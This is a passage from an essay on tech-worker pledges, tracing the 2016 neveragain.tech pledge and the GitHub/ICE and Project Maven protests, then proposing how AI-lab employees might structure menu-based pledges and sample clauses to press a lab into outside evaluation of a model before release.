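The neveragain.tech pledge began with about 60 signatures, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. Tarnoff's *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement* reports that it gained 1,300 in its first 48 hours and nearly 3,000 before the organisers closed it after eight days. Volunteers checked the signatures by hand. The organisers explain in *About the pledge organizers* that they wanted specific promises because empty gestures can stop people from taking real action. They also warned that signers could lose their jobs, and asked supporters not to pressure anyone.

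Within days, Apple, Google and Uber said they would not help build a Muslim registry, which the ACLU partly credits to the pledge. But nobody is known to have asked these companies to build one. *Taking a stand for ethical tech*, in Linux Pro Magazine, reports that Facebook said no one had asked it to.

The promise to resign never faced a clear test, because Trump never created the Muslim registry that the signatories feared. On 23 December 2016, the US Department of Homeland Security removed the rules for an old programme that had required certain foreign visitors, mostly from Muslim-majority countries, to register with the government (DHS, 2016).

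The deportation part of the 2016 promise came closer to being tested. In 2019, employees of Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub objected to GitHub's contract with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Microsoft staff wrote a letter against it but withheld their names for fear of retaliation (Fortune, 2019). At least five GitHub employees quit over it (Chan, *At least five employees quit GitHub over its contract with ICE*, 2019). More recently, over 900 Google employees signed a petition against the company's contracts with immigration agencies (Bloomberg Government, *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts*, 2026). There are no known reports that any of these people were keeping the 2016 promise.

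It isn't even clear that the promise applied. The pledge's introduction said that signatories refused to "facilitate mass deportations", but its specific commitments mentioned only databases and the misuse of data. GitHub sells tools for storing and sharing code, which those commitments didn't mention. Signatories could therefore disagree about whether the pledge required them to act over the contract or let them carry on working.

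An organiser of the later campaign against Project Maven told Tarnoff that the campaign was the Never Again pledge "in action", and added that no manager would ever hand staff a project titled "Muslim database". Managers at an AI lab likewise will not give a dangerous training run a name that reveals the danger, so signatories need a trigger they can recognise even when the project has an ordinary name, or someone they trust to decide when the trigger has occurred.

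### Matching actions to people

Not every employee can take every action. Safety staff have little capability work to refuse, but in California they can report some dangers with more legal protection than their colleagues have. Engineers on work visas may be able to speak out but not to quit, so refusing work is better suited to engineers with scarce skills and secure residence. Executives lack the labour-law protection that other staff may have, and would do better to resign and explain why publicly than to obstruct the board.

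Because of these differences, people could take different actions at the same time instead of all going through the same steps in order. Safety staff could report a danger on the same day that engineers refuse to work on the model and a senior researcher announces a resignation date.

### A menu or a single action?

If employees are able to take different actions, organisers could let them choose from a menu. A survey of machine learning researchers in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) suggests that this would attract more signatories. Of the 225 who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would respond to a decision to do such work by actively avoiding the project, and 61% said they would sign a petition.

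At least 36% must have chosen both actions (75% + 61% − 100%). A pledge that required both would have suited between 36% and 61% of these opponents, while one that let people choose either action would have suited at least 75%. People may be less willing to act in a real dispute than their answers suggest. The answers also show that some people would rather quietly avoid a project than sign a petition.

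Letting signers choose from a menu of actions makes it harder for managers to judge the threat. Suppose 300 people sign, of whom 170 promise only to speak out, 100 to speak out and refuse work, and 30 to do both and then quit. If the organisers publish only the total, managers may assume that almost nobody would quit. They would worry more about a pledge whose only action was quitting, even if just 100 people signed it. The May 2026 walk-away pledge has this weakness, because it counts a researcher on holiday the same as one who walks out.

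Organisers can fix most of this by publishing a separate count for each action. In the example, managers would see 300 people ready to speak, 130 ready to refuse and 30 ready to quit. Each action also needs its own threshold, so that the 30 don't have to quit because 270 people who will stay also signed. The drawback is that managers would learn how few people will quit. Organisers could withhold that count until it reached the threshold, provided they told everyone in advance.

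A single action is still better when the plan depends on a few people doing the same thing, such as five specialists stopping a training run. For a larger group with different jobs and visas, it seems better to offer several actions and count the signers for each one separately.

### Three sample clauses

Suppose signatories want an outside evaluator to finish testing a lab's next model, called Model A, before its release. They would need a lawyer to adapt the wording, and American signatories should add a demand about their own working conditions if they want a better claim to labour-law protection. A clause on speaking out might read:

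> If 200 employees have signed by 1 March, I will publish the attached statement under my name that day and stand by it for 90 days. My duty ends sooner if the lab gives the evaluator access to Model A.

The word "access" leaves a loophole, because the lab could end everyone's duty by letting the evaluator use a restricted version of the model for one afternoon. The clause should specify the tests and the access they require.

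The second step could be a refusal:

> If 100 employees have signed this clause and the evaluator has not finished the tests by 15 March, I will do no work on releasing Model A for 60 days. I will not take over such work from a colleague who refuses it. I will continue my other work. This commitment ends sooner if the evaluator confirms that the tests are complete.

If the clause covers only Model A, the lab could release a slightly altered version as Model B. Google staff faced a similar problem in 2018, when they learned of a censored search engine for China soon after defeating Project Maven. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) quotes two employees who called opposing one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". The clause should therefore also cover any model that the lab builds from Model A or trains with at least as much computing power as Model A.

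If the refusal fails, the last clause takes effect:

> If 100 employees have signed this clause, I will give notice on 15 May unless the lab has agreed in writing to wait for the evaluator's report. For 12 months after leaving, I will not do capability work at any frontier lab.

The lab could agree on 14 May, wait until the signatories have gone back to work, and release the model in June without the report. To prevent this, the clause should reinstate the duty to quit if the lab breaks its agreement within a year. The organisers would then have to check that at least 100 of the signatories still worked at the lab.
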